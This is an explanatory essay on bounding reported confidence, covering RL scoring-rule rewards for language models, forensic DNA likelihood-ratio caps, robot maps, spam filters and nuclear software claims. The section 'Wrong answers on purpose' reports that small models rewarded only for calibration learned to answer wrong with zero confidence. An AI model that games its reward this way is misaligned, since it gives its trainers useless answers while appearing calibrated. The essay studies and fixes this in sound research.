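
Engineers also use scoring rules as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's confidence in an option is the probability that it picks that option, it earns the highest average reward by always picking its favourite, which means a confidence of 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

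Subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward corrects the incentive. If the model picks an option with probability 0.9, the reward is 0.1 when that option is right and −0.9 when it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that this reward changes the model, on average, exactly as lowering half its Brier score would. *SanSi* (2026) compared the method with ordinary supervised training in three pairs of runs. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower with the method in every pair, ranging from 0.064 to 0.093 compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

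Models trained with different proper scoring rules can learn different things. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, each with a different proper rule as the reward, and tested them on 965 other questions. The table shows three of the versions. The Beta(8,8) rule gives most of its weight to errors near 0.5.

| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
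|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 |

The small differences between the log and Brier versions may be due to chance, but the Beta(8,8) version was almost as badly calibrated as the untrained model. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, which suggests that the untrained model's probabilities for unlikely events were too high.

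The researchers gave unreadable answers a log score of −8 and clipped forecasts at 0.001 so that the worst readable forecast would score about −6.9. Without the clip, a confident forecast that proved wrong could have scored worse than an unreadable answer. They acknowledge that the clip also weakens the penalty for overconfidence about unlikely events.

Training can distort a proper score even without a cap. A popular method called GRPO takes the rewards for several attempts at the same question, subtracts their average from each, and then usually divides by their spread. Ye and colleagues show that this division changes the probability that training pushes reports towards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 and all the attempts report something close to 0.9. Their rewards differ about nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes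 this ninefold imbalance, which multiplies the target odds by nine, from 9:1 to 81:1. Training then pushes the reports towards 0.988, and the target rises as the reports rise.

In the experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened both log and Brier scores, while accuracy hardly changed. A cap would stop forecasts from drifting past its limit, but leaving out the division removes the cause of the drift. Ye and colleagues left it out and used Brier rewards at several dates before each event, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 41.6% to 50.5%. The model's Brier score, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

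### Wrong answers on purpose

A model that chooses both an answer and a confidence can exploit a proper score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that small models learned to do this (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). When they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model with only the log or Brier score of its stated confidence, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

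If a model answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 that is 0.21, whereas a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0 has no penalty. Adding 1 for a right answer makes the expected reward p − p(1 − p), or p², which always rises with p. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. The model then does better on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong with confidence 0.

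Tan and colleagues observed this pattern on reading questions with some of the source documents removed. On the hardest of these, accuracy was 21.0% with a plain right-or-wrong reward, 20.3% with the ordinary Brier penalty, 9.6% with double that penalty, and 2.0% with a reward of 1 for a right answer plus the log score.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of the ordinary Brier version to the limit on its penalty, which log loss lacks. Tan and colleagues' results show that a limit is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. The double Brier penalty has a limit and still fails. Tan and colleagues also constructed a reward with no limit on its penalty that gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. It kept accuracy close to normal on most of their datasets, though not on one set of mathematics problems.

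A cap can repair a log reward if the designer also reduces the weight of the log score. With a weight k, the expected reward for an honest model is

p + k[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The slope of the expected reward is 1 + k ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of being right. Tan and colleagues set k to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, so the slope is negative only when p is below 1/203. The model would therefore gain from a deliberate mistake only on questions it has almost no chance of getting right. They propose clipping its stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, or about 0.5% and 99.5%. The expected reward is then the same for every p below the lower limit, so a deliberate mistake gains nothing.

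## Choosing the limit: very large likelihood ratios in forensic science

Tan and colleagues could calculate limits on a model's confidence from its reward formula. Forensic laboratories have no such formula, but some also limit the numbers they report. Software that compares DNA profiles often gives a likelihood ratio above a trillion, and British and American guidelines differ on whether a court should be given the full number.

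### How a DNA comparison reaches a trillion

A DNA profile lists the variants, or alleles, that a person carries at certain places on their chromosomes, called loci. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. Suppose the profile of a bloodstain matches a suspect's. If the blood is the suspect's, a match is certain. If it came from an unknown, unrelated person, the probability of a match is the share of people who have that profile. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by this match probability. The Forensic Science Regulator explains this in its guidance for British laboratories, *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026).

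If two alleles make up 20% and 25% of a population's alleles at one locus, the probability that a person has that pair is 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1. The standard British profile covers 16 loci. If the loci are independent and the pair at each one is this common, the full profile has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the likelihood ratio is 10¹⁶. This ratio comes from multiplying estimated allele frequencies, not from comparing that many people. The British frequencies for South Asian people, for example, come from a sample of 400 alleles per locus, or 200 people.

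A rare allele may be missing from such a small sample. Its estimated frequency is then 0, and calculating the likelihood ratio would require dividing by zero. The Forensic Science Regulator accepts three methods of replacing the zero and doesn't prefer any of them. With 400 alleles in the sample and ten types already seen at the locus, the three methods give frequencies of 0.0125, 0.005 and 0.00025, so the choice of method could change the likelihood ratio by a factor of 50.

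Another adjustment removes most of that difference. People from the same community share alleles more often than national figures suggest, so the guidance adds an allowance for shared ancestry. With the usual allowance, any allele the suspect carries counts as having a frequency of at least about 3%. The three methods then differ by less than 40%, and no single locus can contribute a likelihood ratio above about 600. The allowance sets a minimum for the inputs to the calculation, and geneticists chose its size by measuring how much populations differ.

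### Limiting the evidence does not limit belief

Converting a likelihood ratio into a probability requires prior odds. If ten million other people could have left the blood and nothing else points to the suspect, the prior odds are 1 to 10 million.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds that the blood is the suspect's | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1:10 | 0.09 |
| 10⁹ | 100:1 | 0.990 |
| 10¹² | 100,000:1 | 0.99999 |

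With these prior odds, the blood is probably someone else's even if the likelihood ratio is a million. If a laboratory caps the ratio at 10⁹ and a juror treats the capped figure as exact, the juror's doubt is about 1% instead of the 0.001% that the uncapped ratio would give.

The same cap has a different effect if other evidence has already brought the odds to 1 to 10. A likelihood ratio of 10⁹ then raises the odds to 100 million to 1. The ratios for two independent pieces of evidence, each capped at 10⁹, can also multiply to 10¹⁸. A laboratory that wanted to keep jurors' belief below 0.99 would need to know their prior odds, but it doesn't know them.

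### The American and British limits

The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), made up of forensic scientists from the United States and Canada, advises the FBI on laboratory standards. Its guidelines that took effect in April 2025 allow, but do not require, laboratories to cap the likelihood ratios they report (SWGDAM, 2025). A cap should be no lower than 10¹², and the case record must still contain the calculated value, so a defence expert can find it.

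An earlier SWGDAM draft had the same conditions but opened with the statement that there is "no scientific necessity to cap an LR value". The final text describes a cap as a matter of policy. Neither version gives a reason for setting the minimum at 10¹² rather than, for example, 10¹⁰.

SWGDAM also warns laboratories not to let anyone read the cap as a threshold of identity, above which the DNA must be the suspect's. That reading would be wrong if the suspect had an identical twin. The likelihood ratio may be 10¹⁵ when the suspect is compared with an unrelated stranger, but it is 1 when the suspect is compared with the twin, because a match is equally likely whichever twin left the DNA.

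SWGDAM is much less cautious about very small likelihood ratios. It lets a laboratory replace the number with the word "excluded" once the ratio falls below a threshold, which can be as high as 1/100. If other evidence had put the odds that the suspect contributed to a sample at 1,000:1, a ratio of 1/100 would still leave them at 10:1. Reporting "excluded" would then have the same fault as reporting a probability of 0.

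The British limit is a thousand times lower. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends reporting any likelihood ratio above 10⁹ as "in excess of one billion" or "at least one billion". Laboratories used to write "in the order of one billion", which the guidance discourages because the calculated value may be many orders of magnitude higher.

A limit of one billion is practical because even the most common full profile gives a likelihood ratio of about 10¹². A laboratory with a full match therefore knows that the ratio exceeds a billion without calculating it. The guidance makes an exception for an older test with ten loci. On that test, the most common profile among people of East or Southeast Asian descent has a ratio of only 550 to 663 million, so the laboratory has to do the calculation.

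Clipping hides from the reader that the number has been changed. The British wording, "at least one billion", avoids this by showing that there is a limit, and it is true whether the likelihood ratio is 10⁹ or 10¹⁵. An automated system could similarly report "at least 0.99".

### When the laboratory makes a mistake

Neither guideline bases its limit on laboratory error, although error is the best argument for having one. Suppose that once in 100,000 cases a laboratory mixes up or contaminates samples in such a way that an innocent suspect appears to match. That rate is only an assumption, but it shows how the calculation works. With a match probability of 10⁻¹², the probability that the laboratory reports a match with a suspect who did not leave the blood is

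10⁻¹² × (1 − 10⁻⁵) + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The likelihood ratio of the laboratory's report is therefore about 100,000, not a trillion. With prior odds of 1 to 10 million, the probability that the blood is the suspect's falls from 0.99999 to about 0.01. Testing more loci would not help, because a match probability of 10⁻¹⁵ gives the same result. The calculation uses the same formula as for a faulty argument, with the error rate as the chance of a flaw.

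The relevant error rate includes only mistakes that produce a match with this particular suspect. It is lower than the laboratory's overall error rate, because most mix-ups would produce no match or a match with somebody else, but it is probably still far higher than one in a trillion.

If a laboratory reports a false match once in 100,000 cases, a cap of 10⁹ is 10,000 times too high and a cap of 10¹² is ten million times too high. A cap of 10⁵ would suit that laboratory but not one with a different error rate. Having a second laboratory test fresh samples does more good than any cap. If the two laboratories make mistakes independently, both will report the same false match at most once in ten billion cases.

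### Turing's rule and the size of a test

SWGDAM suggests that laboratories explain a likelihood ratio with a result it calls Turing's rule. For people who did not contribute to a sample,

P(likelihood ratio ≥ x) ≤ 1/x

At most one non-contributor in a thousand should get a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more. By definition, a result with a ratio of at least x is at least x times as probable for a contributor as for a non-contributor. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 for a contributor, so they add up to at most 1/x for a non-contributor.

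The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. SWGDAM's draft guidelines described the expected rate as roughly 1/x, and the final version corrected this to "at most" 1/x. The paper *Are low LRs reliable?* used real and simulated data and found that the actual rate was well below the limit.

A laboratory can test its software by comparing a sample with many people known not to have contributed to it. If more than one in x of them gets a likelihood ratio of x or more, the software is probably overstating the evidence. But by the rule of three, confirming that no more than one non-contributor in x reaches a ratio of x takes about 3x comparisons in which none does. With a million comparisons, a laboratory can check ratios up to about 330,000, but checking a ratio of 10¹² would take about three trillion.

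Laboratories usually generate the profiles of non-contributors by computer, so they can easily produce large numbers of them. However, the computer draws each allele according to its frequency in a database. If it draws each locus separately, the test assumes that the loci are independent. The test also can't measure how often somebody mislabels a tube.

Some laboratories have used such tests to set a limit near the middle of the scale. They find the largest likelihood ratio that any non-contributor got and call any lower ratio inconclusive. SWGDAM opposes this, and its figures for one mixture of two people's DNA show why.

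| Non-contributors tested | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 34,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 270,000 |

With the same software and sample, a laboratory that tested 10,000 profiles would dismiss ratios below 85, while one that tested a million would dismiss ratios below 270,000. The more thorough laboratory would therefore discard more evidence. The results fit Turing's rule, which allows up to three or four non-contributors in a million to reach 270,000.

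*Testing likelihood ratios produced from complex DNA profiles* says that confirming Turing's rule in a single case is of limited use because theory already guarantees it, and favours checking the average likelihood ratio instead. Gittelson, Buckleton and colleagues explain in *Validating Software for Probabilistic Genotyping* that this average should be 1 for non-contributors. The check works for mixtures, where many people get moderate ratios, but fails for a full profile from one person. If the match probability is 10⁻¹², one non-contributor in a trillion gets a ratio of a trillion and all the others get 0. The true average is 1, but a test of a million non-contributors will almost certainly give an average of 0.

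### Calculating a limit from test data

Experts who compare voices, faces or glass fragments have no equivalent of the allele frequencies that DNA analysts multiply, so their software gives each pair of samples a score, and a statistical model converts the score into a likelihood ratio. A simple model fits one bell curve to the scores of pairs known to come from the same source and another to the scores of pairs from different sources. The likelihood ratio for a given score is the height of the first curve at that score divided by the height of the second. In the far tails, where there are few or no test pairs, this ratio can become enormous.

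Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* (2018), compared ways of preventing overstated likelihood ratios. Vergeer and colleagues had proposed one of them, empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB), in 2016. The upper bound is the largest likelihood ratio the system can report without one more misleading result making it worse than useless.

Suppose a system has compared 100 pairs from the same source and 100 from different sources, and none of the results was misleading. ELUB adds one imaginary error to each group, so each error rate becomes 1/101. Now imagine a court that starts from even odds and considers a false match t times as bad as a missed one, where t is more than 1. It should declare a match only when the likelihood ratio exceeds t. If a missed match costs 1, the court's expected costs are in proportion to

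- 1/101 + t/101 if it uses the system
- 1 if it ignores the system and never declares a match.

Using the system is better only if t is below 100. ELUB therefore clips the ratios, replacing any above 100 with 100 and any below 1/100 with 1/100. The limit rises as the test record grows.

The other methods use shrinkage, which moves every likelihood ratio towards 1, and moves it further when data are scarce. One version, which is Bayesian, replaces the bell curves with curves that have fatter tails, because a small sample may have given a misleading average or spread. The other adds imaginary data to logistic regression, a method that estimates directly how the odds of a common source rise with the score. Morrison and Poh added imaginary points with a total weight of five real points, split evenly between "same source" and "different source". These points make the odds rise more slowly with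 the score, much as temperature scaling does, and have less effect as real data accumulate.

Morrison and Poh give the example of a real case in which a voice on a telephone recording belonged to one of two sisters. The experts had five recordings of each sister, made on the same mobile phone.

| Method | Likelihood ratio in favour of the younger sister |
|---|---|
| Bell curves, no limit | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
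| Bayesian shrinkage | 2,439 |
| ELUB | 5 |
| Logistic regression with shrinkage | 4.6 |

Every method also assigned all ten known recordings to the right sister, so the voices differed. But ten recordings cannot support odds of more than a quintillion to one. A general cap of 10⁹ would have lowered the odds to a billion to one, which is hardly better supported.

With larger datasets, the choice of model mattered more than the limit. The table gives the log-likelihood-ratio cost, an average log loss scaled so that a system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1 and a perfect system scores 0. For voices and faces, the table shows results for the better of the two systems tested.

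| Method | Voices | Faces | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, no limit | 0.357 | 0.167 | 0.391 |
| Bell curves with ELUB | 0.361 | 0.143 | 0.389 |
| Bayesian shrinkage | 0.374 | 0.159 | 0.413 |
| Logistic regression | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.021 |
| Logistic regression with shrinkage | 0.290 | 0.115 | 0.104 |

The glass scores did not follow bell curves at all. ELUB barely helped there, while logistic regression, which doesn't assume bell curves, cut the measured error by about 95%. Adding shrinkage to logistic regression made every result worse, especially for the glass system, which had been the most accurate.

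Morrison and Poh still prefer logistic regression with shrinkage because they think avoiding overstated evidence is worth some loss of accuracy, a benefit the cost measure does not include. They admit that five imaginary points may have been too many and that any choice is arbitrary. They advise experts to fix the number before seeing the data, so they did not rerun the tests with a smaller one.

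However, shrinking likelihood ratios towards 1 is not always cautious, because it weakens evidence that a suspect is innocent as much as evidence of guilt. In the sisters' case, anything that protects one sister counts against the other. SWGDAM instead treats the value most favourable to the suspect as the cautious one. If calculations for three population groups give likelihood ratios of 4, 1 and 0.1 and the laboratory reports only one, it should generally report 0.1 rather than 1.

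### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that a likelihood ratio, whatever its size, is as personal as a prior. Under Bayes' rule, jurors should multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. The theory doesn't justify using the expert's ratio instead, which depends on modelling choices that another competent expert might not make.

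Lund and Iyer illustrate this with simulated fingerprints. Software compared 100,000 pairs of prints from different fingers, and no pair scored above 36. If a new pair scores 38, the likelihood ratio depends on how rare such a score is among different fingers, and the data contain no example. Many curves fit the recorded scores well but give different estimates of how common higher scores are. Lund and Iyer want experts to report the range of likelihood ratios that reasonable models produce, starting from weak assumptions and adding stronger ones step by step.

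Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) defend the likelihood ratio with an argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Let x be the probability of the evidence if the prosecution is right and y its probability if the defence is right, and suppose the value of the evidence depends only on these two numbers. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, halves both probabilities but should not change the value of the evidence. Only measures that depend on x/y alone stay the same under every such change. This is a good argument for expressing evidence as a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't show that the expert's x and y are right, which is what Lund and Iyer dispute.

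Gittelson and colleagues replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* that everybody already agrees jurors should not accept an expert's ratio without further thought, and that Lund and Iyer were therefore attacking a practice nobody advocates. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, cite published advice that comes close to advocating it. For instance, Robertson and Vignaux recommended in 1992 that an expert tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Jurors who hear that sentence are unlikely to realise that they should work out a ratio of their own.

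The 2022 paper shows how they could. Suppose an expert declares that two samples have the same source, and a juror knows nothing about the expert's record except that the declaration is more likely when it is true. If the juror treats all error rates consistent with this as equally likely, the probability of the declaration averages 2/3 when it is true and 1/3 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, however certain the expert sounds. If tests show that the expert makes this declaration for 95% of same-source pairs and 5% of different-source pairs, the ratio is about 16 after 100 tests on each kind of pair and approaches 19 as the number of tests grows.

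The same reasoning applies to an expert with a perfect record. If the expert has made 1,000 correct declarations and no false ones on 1,000 different-source pairs, the juror's likelihood ratio is about 1,000. ELUB gives almost the same limit, and the rule of three gives about a third of it. A test record alone therefore supports a likelihood ratio roughly as large as the number of tests, and any larger ratio has to come from a model.

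Vergeer (2023), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, argues that every common type of system for calculating likelihood ratios performs better under proper scoring rules than relying on prior odds alone. But the analysis assumes that each system is well calibrated, and nobody can check this for ratios far beyond any test record.

Lund and Iyer accept that numerical ratios may be justified for good DNA samples from one person or a few, because reasonable models would largely agree about them. Geneticists have independent grounds for multiplying frequencies across loci, including studies of how people inherit neighbouring loci. So a ratio of 10¹² for a clear profile can be sound as a statement about the DNA, even though the laboratory's report of it is weaker evidence. The model that gave 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for the sisters had no such support.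 A language model that reports 0.999999 for its own answer usually has none either, and unless it has some further check on that answer, its test record should limit the confidence it reports.

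## How receiving systems are built to use bounded confidence

Whether a limit on confidence does harm depends partly on the program or person receiving the number. Some programs work better with a limit because their designers planned for one. When the limit is added later, a program may never act, or may rate a nearly certain plan as likely to fail.

### A robot's map

*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes free software that builds three-dimensional maps for robots. It divides space into small cubic cells and stores the log odds that each cell contains something solid. Each cell starts at 0, an even chance. A laser beam that ends in the cell adds 0.85, and a beam that passes through it subtracts 0.4. The software limits the total to between −2 and 3.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97.

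Suppose a robot takes 100 readings of a closed door, and then somebody opens it. Without the limit, the log odds that the space is occupied would have reached 85. Each reading of the open doorway lowers them by 0.4, so the robot would need 213 of these readings before its map showed the space as probably free. With the limit, the log odds stop at 3.5 after five readings of the closed door, and nine readings of the open doorway are enough.

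| Earlier readings | Contrary readings needed, no limits | Contrary readings needed, with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 "solid" | 213 | 9 |
| 100 "free" | 48 | 3 |

The limits also save memory. The software groups cells in blocks of eight and stores a single value for the block once all eight have reached the same limit. Without limits, neighbouring cells would rarely have exactly the same value. Clipping and merging together cut memory use by up to 44%. For a corridor map with 5-centimetre cells, merging reduced memory use from 74 to 42 megabytes.

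In return, the map no longer distinguishes a wall that the robot has detected five times from one it has detected 5,000 times. This doesn't affect navigation, because the program only checks whether a cell's probability is above a threshold. When Hornung and colleagues built maps from four fifths of their scans, the maps agreed with 95.8% to 98.5% of the cells in the remaining scans. Much tighter limits would do harm, because with a range of 0.4 to 0.6, one stray reflection could move a cell from the lower limit to the upper one.

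OctoMap's limits compensate for something its update rule leaves out, which is that doors open and people move. Suppose there is a probability c that a cell has changed since the last reading. Before each new reading, the probability p that the cell is solid should become

(1 − c)p + c(1 − p)

This is the mixing formula with λ = 2c and a fallback of one half, and the result cannot exceed 1 − c. If c is 0.03, the probability before each reading is at most 0.97, the same as OctoMap's upper limit. Clipping therefore approximates this better model with less computation. A robot mapping a cave should have much wider limits, because almost nothing moves there and c is much smaller.

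### One word in a spam filter

The spam filter in Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) limits the evidence from each word instead of the running total. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and calculated for each word the probability that a message containing it was spam. To judge a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words with probabilities farthest from 0.5, multiplies their odds, and treats the message as spam if the resulting probability is above 0.9.

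Some words appeared in only one of the two collections. "Describe", for example, was in none of the 4,000 spam messages, which would give it a spam probability of 0. A spammer could then have got any message past the filter by including "describe", because zero odds stay at zero whatever the other fourteen words are. Similarly, a word that had appeared only in spam would have caused the filter to block any message containing it.

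Graham therefore kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so that one word can multiply or divide the odds by at most 99. A message with "describe" and fourteen words at 0.99 now has odds of 99¹³ to 1 of being spam. Several words together can still decide the verdict. One spam message got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", which were all at 0.01 in Graham's own mail and together divided the odds by about 9.5 billion.

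The filter's final probabilities can be far too high. Fifteen words at 0.99 give odds of almost 10³⁰ to 1, because the calculation treats the words as independent. But the filter only checks whether the result is above 0.9. Graham found that the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages had probabilities in the middle of the range. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and rejected no legitimate ones.

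Fixed limits don't account for how often a word has appeared. A word found in no legitimate messages gets 0.99 whether it was found in six spam messages or 500. Gary Robinson suggested an alternative, which developers of another filter discussed in *First result from Gary Robinson's ideas*. His method moves each word's probability towards a starting value, and moves it further when the word is rare. In one version, which works like Laplace's rule, the word found in six spam messages gets 0.875 and the one found in 500 gets 0.998.

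### What a floor costs in data compression

Data compression programs give shorter codes to more probable symbols. A symbol with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability one half takes one bit and a symbol with probability one in 1,000 takes about ten. A symbol with probability 0 would need an infinitely long code, so the program could not encode a file that contained it. Every symbol that might appear therefore needs a minimum probability above 0.

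A byte has 256 possible values. If the program mixes its predictions with a uniform distribution to give each value a probability of at least ε, these minimums take up 256ε of the total probability. Encoding a byte then takes at most −log₂(1 − 256ε) more bits than it would with the original predictions.

| Floor | Most a million-byte file can grow | Cost of a byte the model had ruled out |
|---|---|---|
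| 0.001 | 53,000 bytes | 10 bits |
| 10⁻⁶ | 46 bytes | 20 bits |
| 10⁻⁹ | less than 1 byte | 30 bits |

Raising the probability floor from 10⁻⁶ to 0.001 saves ten bits whenever a byte appears that the model had given zero probability, but adds up to 0.43 bits to every other byte. For a model whose other predictions are nearly certain, the higher floor saves bits overall only if the model had given zero probability to at least one in 24 of the bytes that appear, and a model that is wrong that often should be replaced.

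The share of probability used by a floor also grows with the number of symbols. If a language model chooses the next word fragment from 100,000 possibilities, a floor of 10⁻⁶ for each takes up a tenth of the probability. Some compression programs avoid this by reserving one special code to mark a symbol that is missing from the model. The symbol itself then follows in plain form. The program can adjust the code's probability based on how often such symbols appear.

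### Limits on claims about nuclear software

Nuclear plant designers in Britain must work within a limit on how reliable they may claim a computer to be. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that the lowest failure probability anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴ per demand, or one failure for every 10,000 times the plant needs the system to act. Without a strong case for something better, the lowest failure probability they can claim is about 0.3 per demand.

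Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure, according to the guide. By the same arithmetic, a claim of 10⁻⁷ would take 46 million. Besides testing, the limit reflects how complex software is and how hard it is to check. ONR accepts that better methods might one day justify a lower figure.

Some plants need more protection than one computer can provide under this limit, so their designers add a second system. The protection at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. Its designers typically claimed a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the main system and 10⁻⁴ for the backup, which multiply to the required 10⁻⁷ if the two fail independently. But if one in a hundred of the main system's failures had a cause that also disabled the backup, the probability of both failing would be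 about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the target. The station's safety case relied on the backup being simple hardware, which is unlikely to share a fault with software.

ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent. When a plant needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, it therefore expects a simple hardware backup, although it will consider two different computer systems as a special case. It also warns inspectors that modest claims can multiply into a large one. Three minor computer systems, each with a claimed failure probability of 0.3, would together give 0.027. ONR wants the combined claim for such systems to be no lower than about 0.1 in any one fault sequence.

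The limit applies to what a designer may claim about a system, not to the signals the system sends. A protection system that detects overheating still shuts the reactor down, without attaching a probability to the order.

ONR has set no corresponding figure for AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report written for ONR, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be made as reliable as conventional software. It recommends designing the rest of the system to cope with the component's errors. For instance, a face-recognition lock can be set so that most of its mistakes keep authorised people out instead of letting unauthorised people in.

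### Gates that no report can pass

A gate is a rule that lets a program act only if a confidence value is above or below some threshold. Suppose a company pays an invoice automatically when a classifier reports at least 99.5% confidence that the invoice is genuine. If the supplier then caps the classifier's confidence at 99%, every invoice goes to a member of staff, but no error message appears because each part of the program is working as designed. A floor can cause the same problem. If a machine may restart only when the reported probability of a fault is below 0.005, a floor of 0.01 prevents it from ever restarting.

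If the threshold equals the cap, say 0.99, a rule that requires "at least 0.99" accepts reports at the cap, while one that requires "more than 0.99" rejects every report. Designers can find such faults by sending the highest and lowest possible reports through the receiving program and checking that it can still take every intended action.

Gates written as instructions to a language model are less dependable than gates written in code. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested instructions that told models to estimate privately how likely they were to be right, and to ask for help if the estimate was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 100%, a model with any doubt should ask for help. Of the 20 wordings tried on one model, only 13 made it ask for help on more than 80% of the questions.

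### Ties at the limit

Many programs use confidence to decide which cases to check first. When the number of checks is fixed, only the order of the values matters, and clipping makes all values beyond the limit equal, so their order is lost.

Suppose an engineer has time to inspect ten of 1,000 bridges. A program calculates that the probability of collapse this year is 0.0009 for each of ten bridges and 0.000001 for each of the other 990. The ten account for 90% of the total risk, so the engineer should inspect those. If the program can't report a probability below 0.001, it reports 0.001 for all 1,000 bridges. An engineer who then picks ten at random will cover, on average, 1% of the risk.

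Small language models state near-maximum confidence for most answers, which produces ties even without a cap. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87–97% of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale. If 970 of 1,000 answers are tied at the top and a reviewer can check only 50, the reviewer can take the 30 lower-rated answers but has to choose the other 20 at random.

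*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) counts the different confidence levels that nine language models used on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Across the 25 combinations of model and question set studied, the number ranged from 1 to 13. GPT-4o-mini used only two levels on one set, so an operator who wanted to automate the most confident 70% of cases might find no threshold that selects them. Recalibrating the scores changes their values but cannot separate cases that have the same score.

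Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about every case and combined the answers, which gave up to 282 confidence levels. This took ten times as many queries as asking the model to state a single confidence, and it sometimes ranked the cases less accurately.

A model can already contain a finer score than the "yes" or "no" it reports. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The study used the probability that the model gave to "yes" as the score, because the verdict alone would have produced too many ties. It compared this probability with a score from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the classifier found more of the errors than the probability did in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

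In one of these tests, the two scores had AUROCs that were too close to tell apart, yet the classifier found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when 5% of the answers were checked. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC depends on the average share of errors found across every amount of checking, from none of the answers to all of them. A score can therefore have a good average but find few errors at the amount of checking a company can afford. The classifier needs marked answers for training, and it became less accurate on problems from a different collection.

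### A hundred parts at 0.99

A cap that barely changes each report can greatly change a calculation that combines many of them. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently. If each has a probability of 0.99999, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.999. If a cap reduces each report to 0.99, the calculated probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A program that requires a probability of at least 0.9 before starting would refuse any plan with more than ten steps, even if every step was almost certain to work.

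Floors add up in a similar way. The expected number of collapses across the 1,000 bridges is about 0.01 a year, or one in a century. Putting each bridge at the floor of 0.001 raises that to one a year.

Whether 0.37 is too low depends on the reason for the cap. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw, 0.37 is correct. But often the 1% is the chance that the model behind all the estimates is unsound, and multiplying 100 capped values counts that single doubt 100 times. The designer should multiply the original values, then allow for the shared doubt once. If the plan is bound to fail when the model is unsound, this gives 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989.

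A receiver needs to know how failures are related, as well as the capped values, to calculate the chance that every step succeeds. If 100 steps each succeed with probability 0.99, the chance that they all succeed could be as high as 0.99, if a shared cause makes them all fail together. It could also be as low as 0, if exactly one step fails every time and each step is equally likely to fail.

### Sending more than one number

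Most of these faults arise because several receivers have to use the same number. A system can instead keep the original value and send the limit separately. For example, when a camera system identifies a part on a production line, its complete report might contain the following fields.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| In-model probability that the identification is correct | 0.99998 |
| Probability that the model is sound for this image | 0.98 |
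| Probability of a correct identification if it is not | 0.6 |
| Overall probability | 0.992 |
| Text shown to the operator | "at least 99%" |

The overall probability is 0.98 × 0.99998 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 0.992. A program that decides whether to use this one part needs only that result. A program that combines reports on 100 parts from the same camera needs the separate figures 0.98, 0.99998 and 0.6, so that it counts a faulty camera once rather than 100 times. The probability that the model is sound, here 0.98, can come from a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The words "at least" show that a figure is a limit, as they do in British DNA reports.

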